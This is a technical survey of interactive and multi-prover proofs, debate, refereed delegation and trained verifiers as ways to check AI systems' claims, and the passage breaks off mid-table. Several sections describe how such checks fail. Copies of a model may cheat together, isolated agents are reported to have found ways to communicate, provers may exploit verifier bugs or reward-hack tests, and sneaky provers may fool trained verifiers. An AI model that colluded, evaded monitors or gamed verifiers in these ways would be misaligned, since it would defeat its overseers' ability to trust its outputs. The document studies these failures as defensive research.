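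The table applies this to two 256-bit functions. The guaranteed minimum comes from Fischlin and Lehmann's *Security-Amplifying Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash Functions*.

| Steps to find a collision in each function | Guaranteed minimum for the joined hash | Joux's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ and 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁹ | about 2¹³⁵ |
| 2⁶⁰ and 2¹²⁸ | about 2¹²⁸ | about 2¹²⁸ |
| 2⁶⁰ and 2⁶⁰ | 2⁶¹ | about 2⁶⁷, if the second attack can search among the messages from the first |

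Joining two hashes is therefore good insurance against a break of one function, but adds little if both are sound or both are broken.

Merkle trees may do better than the last row indicates, because Joux's method needs messages of 128 blocks and a node in a tree of joined hashes has only two. Fischlin and Lehmann prove that if messages are short enough (fewer than 64 blocks for 256-bit functions), being able to find collisions in each function separately gives an attacker almost no help against the two together. They suggest using the joined hash at every node of a tree. But their proof covers only functions built like SHA-256, and it treats the inner parts of those functions as random apart from the collisions. A real attack might exploit more of the structure.

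The two functions should also have little in common. Joux mentions that the encryption program PGP at some point computed SHA-1 twice with different starting constants, and one good attack on SHA-1 might have broken both. A customer might think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance, for each function, that a model has secretly broken it. If the two breaks are independent, the chance that the model has broken both is one in a million. But if a model that can break one has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the other, the chance is one in ten thousand.

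A different precaution stops the prover from preparing a collision in advance. In the definition that Fischlin and Lehmann use, the attacker learns which function to break only after a random key is drawn. A verifier can get a similar effect with SHA-256 by starting each session with 32 random bytes that the prover must put in front of every input. The verifier also sets a deadline for the root. Once the prover has sent the root, finding a new collision no longer helps, because the prover would need an input that matches a hash already in the tree.

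Suppose an attack takes 2⁸⁰ hash computations and the prover can do a billion billion per second. The attack would take two weeks, about 2,000 times longer than a ten-minute deadline allows. A deadline doesn't stop fast attacks, such as the known attacks on MD5, which take seconds. Random bytes at the front of the input don't prevent those attacks either, because they work from any starting state.

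The honest prover has to hash everything again in each session, but this takes little time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports hashing the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, along with twice as much data from its training, in about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. A bigger problem is that nothing links a new root to the model that an independent evaluator tested, unless someone with the weights recomputes the root under the new key. Fresh keys therefore work better for a run's intermediate values, which need a new commitment every time anyway.

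A verifier that sends fresh keys is already online, so it can also send its own random challenges instead of using the Fiat–Shamir transformation. A prover that found a hash collision within the deadline would still defeat the protocol.

### Two provers that cannot talk to each other

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, replaced the hardness assumption with physical separation. Two provers with unlimited computing power may plan together beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin. Ben-Or and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects who prepare a joint alibi before the police question them in separate rooms.

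Separating the provers is enough to build a commitment. The provers, A and B, agree beforehand on a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. When they commit to a bit m, the verifier tosses a coin and shows the result only to A. A sends m + r for heads or m − r for tails, computed modulo 3. To open the commitment, B sends r.

For example, if r and m are both 1, A sends 2 on heads and 0 on tails. To make the verifier read m as 0 instead, B would have to send 2 on heads and 0 on tails, but B hasn't seen the coin. If B guesses wrong, the verifier gets m = 2, which isn't a bit, and knows that the provers cheated. B guesses right half the time, so k repetitions reduce B's chance of success to 1/2ᵏ. The commitment also hides m completely, because r is random. A single prover cannot make a commitment that both hides and binds against unlimited computing power.

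Two provers can also replace the Merkle tree in Kilian's protocol. The verifier asks A for the ten places in the PCP that its check requires, then asks B for one of the ten, chosen at random. B doesn't know the other nine, so its answers amount to one fixed string. If the claim is false, this string fails the check with probability at least 1/2. When it fails, A can pass only if at least one of its answers differs from the string, and the verifier asks B about that place with probability at least 1/10. The verifier therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 1/20 in each round.

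About 1,080 sequential rounds reduce the error to 1/2⁸⁰. With 32-byte values, the provers send about 380 kilobytes in total. This is less than the megabyte in Kilian's protocol because the values don't need authentication paths.

In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two separated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every claim in *NEXP*, the class of claims whose certificates may be exponentially long (MIP = NEXP). The verifier can therefore check claims about evidence too long for it to read, without any hardness assumption. Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues began the study of how efficient such proofs are in practice (*Verifiable computation using multiple provers*, 2014). They hoped to avoid the narrow range of computations that practical single-prover proofs can handle and the computationally heavy setup that arguments required at the time.

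Both provers need the evidence, so a company would have to run two machines that each hold its weights. A short hash is also not enough to identify the model, because provers with unlimited computing power, whether one or two, can find other weights that match it.

The protocol fails completely if the provers can communicate. In the commitment above, B can open m either way if it learns a single bit, the coin toss. A verifier can use distance to prevent this. For example, it can question two provers 1,000 kilometres apart at the same moment and require each to answer within three milliseconds. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel that far, so no signal can pass between them in time. Software barriers on a shared network are much weaker, because the verifier has to know every channel the provers might use.

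### One honest provider among several

The two provers above may both be dishonest, but checking takes much less work if the customer assumes that at least one is honest. Ben-Or and colleagues mention early work by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz on a verifier that questions several oracles, all but one of which may lie. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, turned this idea into a practical method called *refereed delegation*. The customer gives the same computation to several providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the customer, finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole computation.

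Suppose two providers run a program of a million steps and report different outputs. Each has hashed the machine's complete state after every step and sent the root of a Merkle tree over these hashes, as *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes. The referee asks both for the hash after step 500,000 and finds that they match, so the runs diverged later. The hashes after step 750,000 differ, those after step 625,000 match, and so on. Each question halves the interval, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so after about twenty rounds a single step remains. If that is step 700,000, for example, the providers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step and rejects the provider with the wrong result.

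The cheating provider may also lie during the search, for example by copying the honest provider's hash, but this only changes where the search ends. The two providers still agree on the state before the last remaining step and disagree on the state after it, and the honest provider can show that its version is right.

Refereed delegation in this form is only computationally sound because it relies on hashes. The referee treats two states as equal if their hashes match, and it uses Merkle paths to read only the part of the state that the disputed step needs. A provider that could find collisions could agree on a hash and later reveal a different state. Canetti and colleagues' *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) also describes a one-round, statistically secure protocol without this weakness, but it applies only to circuits that are shallow and regular enough.

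Verde adapts the method to neural networks. The referee finds the first training or inference step where two providers' runs differ, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as a matrix product. It recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power and memory needed to run the model. Verde replaces binary search with rounds in which each provider sends up to a hundred hashes, so three rounds are enough to search a million steps. If the providers save a hundred checkpoints, they have to repeat only about 1% of a training run during a dispute, but the checkpoints take up several terabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model.

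Two honest providers must get exactly the same result, so Arun and colleagues also wrote software that fixes the order of floating-point additions. It roughly doubled the inference time of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With two providers, the total computation is about four times that of an ordinary run, compared with 50 to 90 times for Solberg's proof. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the software uses 32-bit numbers on a single GPU, while most providers use faster formats and many GPUs. Integer models such as Solberg's wouldn't need this software.

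The customer pays for two runs even if nobody cheats, and at least two providers need the weights, so this method suits open models better than secret ones. Blockchain networks such as Arbitrum and Optimism use it to settle disputes about transactions.

If every provider is dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their outputs. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the referee checks nothing. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may also fail together, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre.

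### Are copies of one model separate?

Two copies of the same model can serve as the provers in a multi-prover proof. The proof is sound even if the provers have planned every answer together and share the same random numbers, so it doesn't matter if the copies think alike. They only need to be kept from communicating during the proof. This is hard to guarantee for AI agents on a shared network. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

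Refereed delegation has the opposite requirements. The providers may communicate freely, but at least one must stay honest. Copies of one model may fail this requirement because they may all be dishonest in the same situation. Suppose two AI agents run the providers' servers, and each has a 1% chance of cheating on a given task. If their choices are independent, both cheat on about one task in 10,000. If they are copies that respond to the same task in the same way, both cheat on about one in 100, and the second provider adds no protection. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, because each could work out what the other would do.

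Using models from different companies makes identical behaviour less likely, though models with similar training data may still share weaknesses. For an execution claim, it is safer to have simple, fixed software rerun the computation on a machine that no AI agent administers. Shared weaknesses are also a concern in debate between two models, where a human judge replaces the referee.

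## What if correctness depends on human judgement or outside data?

An approval claim depends on a human judge. Theorists treat the judge as an oracle, and they do the same with outside data, such as a web page that a model looks up halfway through a task. The prover and the verifier can both question the oracle, but a human answer takes far longer than a machine step, so a useful protocol can ask the judge only a few questions.

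### Why the classical theorems need a formula

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point. In the earlier example, it put (5, 7) into xy + 3x + 2 and got 52. Suppose the four values 2, 2, 5 and 6 are scores that a human gives to four passages, labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). No passage has the label (5, 7), so the verifier cannot ask the human for the value there. It could calculate the value from the four scores, but with 10,000 passages it would need all 10,000 scores, so the protocol would save no human work.

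GKR has the same problem, because its equation between layers only covers gates that add or multiply. Complexity theorists proved in the 1990s that no method can avoid this problem in general. If everyone can query a random oracle, there are computations with polynomial memory whose results a single prover cannot prove to a polynomial-time verifier. A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is, so IP = PSPACE does not relativize.

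Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, as claiming that a result on interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This makes sense for approval claims, where a human has the final say and nobody can express that person's judgement as a polynomial. Execution claims and many specification claims involve no oracle, so sum-check and GKR still work for them.

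### A single changed answer

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025) that no succinct argument in the random oracle model can cover every computation that queries the random oracle. This rules out succinct proofs too, since a protocol that is sound against every prover is also sound against bounded ones. Cryptographers wanted such arguments for their own work, because they often need to prove that another argument's verifier accepted, and that verifier may itself query a random oracle (Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*).

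Suppose a computation asks an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the output. A cheating prover can pick a question at random, pretend that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise act as an honest prover would. The verifier can detect this only if it asks the oracle that question itself. If the answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses and the verifier asks 460 of the 10,000 questions, the cheating goes undetected at least 95% of the time.

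This prover does no more work than an honest one, so a hardness assumption would not stop it. To check such computations with few questions, a designer has to add a second prover or restrict which computations or oracles the protocol covers.

### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei added a second prover in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one model claims that every passage of a contract has a court ruling that supports it. With 10,000 passages and 1,000 rulings, there are ten million pairs to compare, but the judge reads only one. The opponent picks the passage that looks weakest, and the defender names a ruling to support it. The defender can always do this if the claim is true, but if it is false, the opponent can pick a passage that no ruling supports.

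Longer claims can alternate many times between "for every" and "there is". Each alternation multiplies the number of combinations but adds only one move to the debate. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a claim, and the judge consults the oracle only about the final position, so two opposed provers can settle every problem in PSPACE, with any oracle.

This theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because finding the best move can mean searching through all possible continuations. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed how an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work. In the simplest version, both debaters know a procedure that consults the human many times. One debater writes out every step, including the answers it expects from the human. The other names the first step it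 thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This resembles refereed delegation, with a human in place of the referee. The honest debater can win just by carrying out the procedure correctly, even if its opponent has far more computing power.

Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on assumptions that may be unrealistic. The two models must have an incentive to oppose each other and be equally able, and one of them must be truthful. Irving and colleagues had themselves noted that the last condition depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If two copies of a model prefer the same wrong answer, the judge hears no objection to it.

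### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes described another difficulty, now known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater may make an argument with a flaw that nobody in the debate can find.

Suppose N is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and the debaters disagree about whether it is prime. The honest debater knows that N is not prime because a quick randomised test shows this without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater argues that N is prime because no number from 2 to 2¹⁰²⁴ divides it. It then splits this claim into two, one for each half of the range, and asks the honest debater which is false.

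Answering such questions reliably is as hard as factoring N. If the honest debater guesses, and the debaters keep halving the range, they reach a single number after 1,024 steps. The judge divides N by this number and almost certainly finds a remainder, so the dishonest debater wins.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the randomised test instead. For a long argument about a contract or a scientific result, there may be no such shortcut. The honest debater might be convinced that one of a thousand steps is wrong without knowing which one, and the judge could not distinguish the flawed argument from a sound one.

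In a protocol with one prover, an honest prover that lacks computing power may fail to prove a true claim, but this never causes the verifier to accept a false one. In a debate, the verifier relies on the honest debater to expose false claims, so limiting that debater's computing power weakens soundness too. Limiting the dishonest debater as well does not help, because the one in the example above computes almost nothing and, like the honest debater, doesn't know where the factors are.

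Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem by having the debaters agree on a procedure that the honest debater can carry out in full. The problem returns when a dishonest debater is allowed to choose how to break a claim into parts.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate* for this case in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is cannot expect to gain by disputing either number.

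An honest debater in this protocol needs only about as much computing power as its opponent, but the protocol requires *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities. A chain of a thousand steps that must all be right is not stable. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right instead of 100%, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of holding. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and an honest prover cannot get those accepted.

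### One prover and a computation that tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues apply a similar condition to the computation itself, and they need only one prover. They call a computation *ε-robust* if, on every input, changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, the oracle answers those questions correctly unless someone changes these answers too. Only the deliberate changes count towards ε.

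The simplest of their protocols for robust computations is an argument:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to this list with a Merkle tree.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the list fits the computation. In other words, given the listed answers, the computation asks the listed questions and produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks random places in the list. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself.

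Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgements and its output is still right if at most 1% of the listed answers, or 100, are wrong. If more than 100 are wrong, each random check has more than a 1% chance of finding a wrong one, so the chance that 460 checks all miss is below 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%. The human makes 460 judgements instead of 10,000. For a computation with ten million judgements that also tolerates 1% errors, 460 checks would still be enough. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million takes 1,375 checks.

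Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks in their theorem, or 200 in this example. There is about a 13% chance that all of them miss. The theorem bounds the soundness error at 1/2, and users can reduce it by repeating the protocol.

The table compares their four theorems. Here ℓ is the number of questions to the oracle, D the circuit depth, n the input length, and d the number of stages, where questions in one stage may depend on answers from earlier ones. The table omits the length of the questions and the security parameters. It also omits logarithmic factors, except in the number of rounds in the last row.

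| Setting | Soundness | Rounds | Verifier's time | Questions the verifier asks the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, one stage | statistical | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Robust computation, d stages | statistical | dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
| Robust computation, any number of stages | computational | constant | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Any computation, low-degree oracle | computational | log n | n | 1 |

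For a robust computation with one stage, the proof and the argument need about the same number of human judgements, and the argument's hardness assumption reduces only the number of rounds and the machine's work. With ten stages, the proof also needs roughly ten times as many judgements as the argument.

### How the proofs manage without a commitment

The two statistically sound protocols use interactive proofs of proximity. In these proofs, the verifier samples a long string and only has to catch errors that affect more than a fraction ε of its positions. *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) describes their construction of such proofs for all properties that suitably regular, shallow circuits can decide. It also covers limits on what these proofs can do in a constant number of rounds.

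For a computation with an oracle, the string is the list of questions and answers. The verifier would normally read places in the string directly, but here only the prover has the list. With one stage, the input and the oracle determine the whole true list. At the end of the protocol, the verifier names the places it wants to read, and the prover sends the entries. The verifier puts these questions to the oracle and uses GKR to check that the computation produces them. These checks force the prover to send the true entries. If the claim is false, then by robustness every list leading to the claimed output differs from the true one in more than a fraction ε of its places, so the proof of proximity rejects.

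With several stages, a cheating prover could alter a few early answers differently from one query to the next. To prevent this, the prover first sends a *checksum* for each stage, a summary based on an error-correcting code. Any two different lists that are both close to the true one have different checksums, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't switch between them. The checksum only has to distinguish lists with few errors, so it can be shorter than the list, unlike a commitment that binds every prover.

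The checksum's length grows with the number of errors allowed. By the formula in the proof, a two-stage computation with 10,000 judgements and a 1% error rate would need two checksums that are together about as long as the full list, so the prover could just send the list instead.

Sending the list also gives a much simpler interactive proof. The verifier's computer reruns the procedure with the listed answers, and the human checks 460 random entries. The error is at most about 1% for any prover, with no hardness assumption. If each entry is a kilobyte, the list is only ten megabytes. The more complicated protocols are useful when a model queries a database billions of times, or when the steps between the questions take more computing than the verifier can do.

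### Oracles that are polynomials

The last theorem in the table does not require a robust computation. It requires the oracle's answers to follow a polynomial of low degree.

Suppose an oracle answers every number q with q², and a computation queries it on 3 and then 5. The prover encodes the queries in the polynomial G(X) = 2X + 1, so that G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. The answers lie on F(X) = (2X + 1)² = 4X² + 4X + 1, which equals 9 at X = 1 and 25 at X = 2. The prover commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation gives the claimed output with these queries and answers. The verifier picks a random point, say 10. The prover opens G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 441, and the verifier queries the oracle on 21 and also gets 441.

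To change the second answer from 25 to 26, a prover could commit to 4X² + 5X instead of F. This still gives 9 at X = 1, but at X = 10 it gives 450. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so in a large field the verifier almost always catches this prover. The verifier can check all the answers with a single question to the oracle, however many there are.

But the oracle must also answer queries that the computation never makes, such as the one about 21. A database of N entries can be extended to a polynomial with a value at every point, but computing that value at a random point takes about N steps, and the verifier has to trust whoever does it. A human judge has no answer to a question that lies "between" two passages of a contract. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

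### Are real judgements robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes anyway and a result that depends on every answer would not mean much. They leave open which real tasks satisfy this assumption.

The paper's own legal contract example shows how easily this fails. The contract is acceptable only if every passage is correct. If one passage out of 10,000 is bad, changing the answer for that passage turns the verdict from "no" to "yes". The 460 random checks would have only a 4.6% chance of including that passage.

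As a remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people, or rephrasing the question, and taking the majority answer. This works against random mistakes by the judges but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and the procedure asks about each one 101 times, for about a million questions in total. The prover only has to change 51 of the answers about the bad passage, or about one in 20,000 of all answers. To have only a 1% chance of missing this, the verifier would need about 91,000 checks, while reading the whole contract once takes 10,000 judgements. More repetitions don't help, because the total number of questions grows as fast as the number of answers the prover must change. The redundancy would only help if each passage affected a large share of the answers, as it does in polynomial encodings, but then a human would have to read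 many passages to answer one question.

The method works much better for claims about averages. Suppose the claim is that a model's answers are helpful at least 80% of the time. Changing 1% of the judgements cannot raise a true figure of 75% to 80%, but it can raise a true figure of 79.5% to 80%. Robustness has to hold on every input, so strictly speaking a fixed threshold never satisfies it, and the protocol needs a margin around the threshold within which it gives no guarantee.

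Inconsistent judges can also cause honest provers to fail, because the protocols treat the oracle as a fixed function and reject after a single mismatch. If a human's answers differ from the prover's recorded answers on 2% of questions, an honest prover passes 460 checks only about once in 11,000 attempts. Even at a disagreement rate of 0.1%, an honest prover fails more than a third of the time.

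The verifier can allow some mismatches if the computation is robust enough. Suppose honest answers differ from the judge's 1% of the time, and the computation still gives the correct result when up to 5% of the answers are wrong. If the verifier accepts up to 12 mismatches in 460 checks, it rejects an honest prover about 0.1% of the time and has less than a 1% chance of accepting a list in which more than 5% of the answers are wrong.

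The protocols also assume that the prover can query the oracle as often as the computation requires. If the oracle is a human, the model has to predict thousands of judgements that nobody actually makes. Somebody also has to write down the procedure that turns individual judgements into a verdict. Nobody knows how to break some tasks down in this way, and Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem.

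### Certifying a model's average score

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, focus on averages and build the margin into the definition. For example, a model's owner might claim that 10% of the model's answers to a certain kind of prompt are harmful. The auditor must accept if the true rate is within one percentage point of the claim and reject if it is more than five points away. The gap g between these limits is four points, and the definition guarantees nothing for rates in between.

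In the simplest protocol, the auditor picks a random sample of prompts. The owner runs the model on all of them, has every answer judged, and sends the verdicts. The auditor checks that the average verdict is close to the claim and then judges a few randomly chosen answers itself. To move the average noticeably, the owner has to lie about a noticeable share of the verdicts, so a few checks are enough. The auditor needs about 1/g evaluations and the owner about 1/g², ignoring constant factors. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better. They also give another protocol with the same counts in which the owner sends far less data.

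One of their formulas gives a sample of about 26,500 prompts for a gap of four points and a 1% chance that the sample is unrepresentative. A false claim then requires wrong verdicts on more than 1% of the sample, so the probability that 460 checks miss all of them is about 1%, as before. Without the owner's help, the auditor would need roughly 6,000 evaluations for a similar chance of error. The total work increases, but the party that wants the certificate does most of it.

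These protocols are interactive proofs, so they hold even against an owner who has unlimited computing power and knows every verdict in advance. The auditor only has to choose its checks after the owner sends the verdicts, and the owner must not change the model after learning the sample.

The source of the prompts also affects how much work the auditor has to do. If a public program generates them from random numbers, the auditor only has to generate the ones it checks. A lottery drawn after the owner has fixed the model could supply the random numbers, and any number of auditors could then reuse the owner's evaluations. Checking ten criteria fixed in advance, instead of one, would increase the sample only from 26,500 to about 38,000. However, the certificate would then apply to generated prompts, and not necessarily to those of real users. To sample real prompts, the auditor has to collect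 about 1/g² of them itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that no interaction with the owner can reduce this number, unless the rate is close to 0 or 100%.

Many other measures are averages or comparisons of averages, including accuracy and several definitions of fairness between groups. Measuring small groups takes more evaluations. If a group makes up 5% of users, a four-point error within the group changes the overall average by only 0.2 points, so the auditor needs about 20 times as many evaluations and the owner about 400 times as many. A generator that directly produces prompts from that group avoids this increase.

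Couteau and colleagues also cover the case where the owner's and auditor's judges disagree. For yes-or-no verdicts, their protocol works as long as the judges disagree on less than g/2 of the answers. With a gap g of four points, this means less than 2%, which may be hard to achieve for a question like harmfulness. The protocol doesn't check that the judges agree this closely. If they disagree on 1% of the answers and the error should be at most 1%, the constants in the proof give about 17,000 evaluations for the auditor. The auditor could test the claim alone with about 26,500, so the owner's help reduces the number of evaluations by only about a third. The constants may be loose, but the reduction clearly shrinks as disagreement grows.

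A certified average also gives little assurance about any particular answer. If a model writes harmful code in response to one prompt in a million, its rate of harmful answers rises by 0.0001 percentage points, and an audit would need a smaller gap than that to detect the change. Even with the owner's help, the auditor would have to judge millions of answers.

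## Can a model be trained to prove its own answers?

An average score doesn't show which of a model's answers are wrong, so *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to prove each answer to a verifier. People write the verifier as an ordinary program for one task and prove a bound on its soundness error. Amit and colleagues call a model that can convince such a verifier *self-proving*.

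### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

Soundness has its usual meaning here, but completeness is weaker, because a trained network will not prove every true claim. Amit and colleagues therefore measure *verifiability*, the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer, averaged over a given distribution of inputs. If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are correct. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high verifiability, because a model can give a correct answer and fail to prove it.

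Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that 2 is the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78, the model supplies the numbers −11 and 13. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any common divisor of 92 and 78 also divides this sum, so none can be larger than 2. The verifier would reject a claim of 4 because 4 does not divide 78, and a claim of 1 because adding multiples of two even numbers never gives 1. The soundness error is zero, and the proof takes one message.

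### Two ways to train the prover

In *transcript learning*, developers train a model on many accepted conversations between an honest prover and the verifier. The model learns to reproduce the honest prover's answers and replies token by token. If the honest prover is efficient, as in GKR, developers can run it to collect the conversations.

Developers can sometimes create training examples by working backwards from the solution. Suppose a model has to prove facts about a prime p by giving the factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, but developers can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The training examples still have to resemble the inputs the model will meet in use.

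Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning works under certain conditions. The number of conversations it needs grows with the square of the proof's length, and halving the permitted failure rate quadruples that number. One condition is that the training objective is concave, meaning roughly that it has no misleading local peaks. Training objectives for neural networks generally don't meet this condition.

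The second method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, needs no honest prover. The model writes its own answers and proofs, a copy of the verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted conversations more likely. The model has to succeed occasionally from the start, because if only one attempt in a million passes, it takes about a million attempts to get one useful example. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transcript learning and continuing with verifier feedback.

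Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture by one of the inventors, gives results for a small transformer:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors. Without them, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, although about 97% of the rejected answers were right. With them, it rejected 3.3%, and more than half of the rejected answers were right.

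Euclid's algorithm is so fast that the verifier could find the divisor itself, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but not that the proofs save the verifier any work. Developers also have to train a new prover for each verifier. Paradise lists as an open problem whether a single model can convince any verifier in some large class.

### What training can do to a fixed verifier

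The soundness theorem covers every prover, including any that training produces. Suppose a model makes a billion attempts to prove false claims to a verifier with a soundness error of 1/2²³. On average, at most about 120 succeed by chance, and training rewards them. But the verifier draws new challenges each time, so the model cannot learn to succeed more often than the soundness error allows.

The deployed verifier must not reuse random seeds from training, or the model could have memorised the replies that pass. The verifier's code must also match the theorem, because training rewards any reply the verifier accepts, including one that exploits a bug like the one in Lean's kernel. An interactive argument also relies on a hardness assumption, and training would reward the model for breaking it.

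Reinforcement learning of this kind is now common. Nathan Lambert and colleagues used a version of it in November 2024 to train the language model Tülu 3, and others have since applied it to medical reasoning and robotics. But Paradise notes that the verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". If the verifier is a set of software tests, for example, a model could earn the reward with code that works only on the tested inputs.

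### When the verifier is trained too

For many tasks nobody can write a sound verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of a programming task whose description is partly in ordinary language and relies on background knowledge. They propose using a smaller, trusted network as the verifier. It learns from labelled examples which questions to ask and when to accept.

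Their work builds on *prover–verifier games*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. The prover sends one message and the verifier decides whether to accept. Training rewards the verifier for deciding correctly and the prover for getting claims accepted. Anil and colleagues hoped that the two networks would reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that this equilibrium would be a sound and complete proof system.

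Whether training a prover and a verifier together produces a valid proof system depends on which one chooses its strategy first. If both choose at once, the prover may send nonsense while the verifier ignores it and guesses. Neither can improve alone, so this is an equilibrium. If the verifier has to choose first and the prover then picks its best reply, the verifier does better with a rule that is hard to exploit. Anil and colleagues showed that such equilibria correspond to valid proof systems if the players may use only certain kinds of strategy. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without this restriction, some problems have equilibria that are not valid proof systems and valid proof systems that are not equilibria.

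In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models. They trained a large model to play two roles, a "helpful" prover rewarded for convincing a smaller verifier of correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover rewarded for convincing it of wrong ones. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also found the solutions easier to check.

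Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over many rounds. With ideal strategies, this extends the problems it can check from NP to PSPACE, and adding a second prover extends them to NEXP. They tested their protocols on a toy problem, where networks had to decide whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, and on a task where language models had to judge whether a program meets its specification.

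The graph problem doesn't need a trained verifier, because the graph game described earlier already has a proven soundness error. The problem is mainly useful for testing whether networks can learn this kind of exchange between prover and verifier. Checking code against an informal description is a more realistic use, because no hand-written verifier exists for it.

### Why tests do not establish soundness

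If a sneaky prover fails to fool a trained verifier in 10,000 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 0.03%. This figure applies only to that prover and that distribution of questions. A prover with a different strategy might succeed every time, and no number of tests can cover provers that haven't been built yet. Even for a single prover, showing an error rate below 1/2²³ would take about 25 million failed attempts.

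Training minimises the verifier's average error, and a low average can also hide a serious weakness. If one kind of false claim makes up a millionth of the training examples, always accepting it adds only a millionth to that average. A cheating prover that can choose its claim will choose that kind. Hammond and Adam-Day consider minimising the largest error instead, but in practice a developer can compute the largest error only over the examples in a dataset.

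A trained verifier also lacks computational soundness, because nobody has shown that fooling it requires solving a problem cryptographers believe is hard. A prover with a copy of the verifier's weights might use gradient descent on ordinary hardware to find a message that convinces it of a false claim. The verifier therefore has only *empirical soundness*, a record of how particular provers have fared against it.

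Developers can train the prover as much as they like without affecting the soundness of a verifier with a proven bound. If they train the verifier, the theorem no longer applies, because it was about the original program. Freezing the trained verifier before deployment does not restore the guarantee. If developers then train the prover further, they need new tests, because the old ones were run on a different prover.

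### Two language models without special training

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026) uses the form of an interactive proof to decide which answers to trust, without training either the prover or the verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest. If challenged, the prover can defend its answer or change it. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

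The table shows results for two pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The last two columns follow approximately from the accuracy figures Sedoc and colleagues report.

| Prover and verifier | Answers reported | Accuracy of reported answers | Wrong answers reported | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | about half | 16% |
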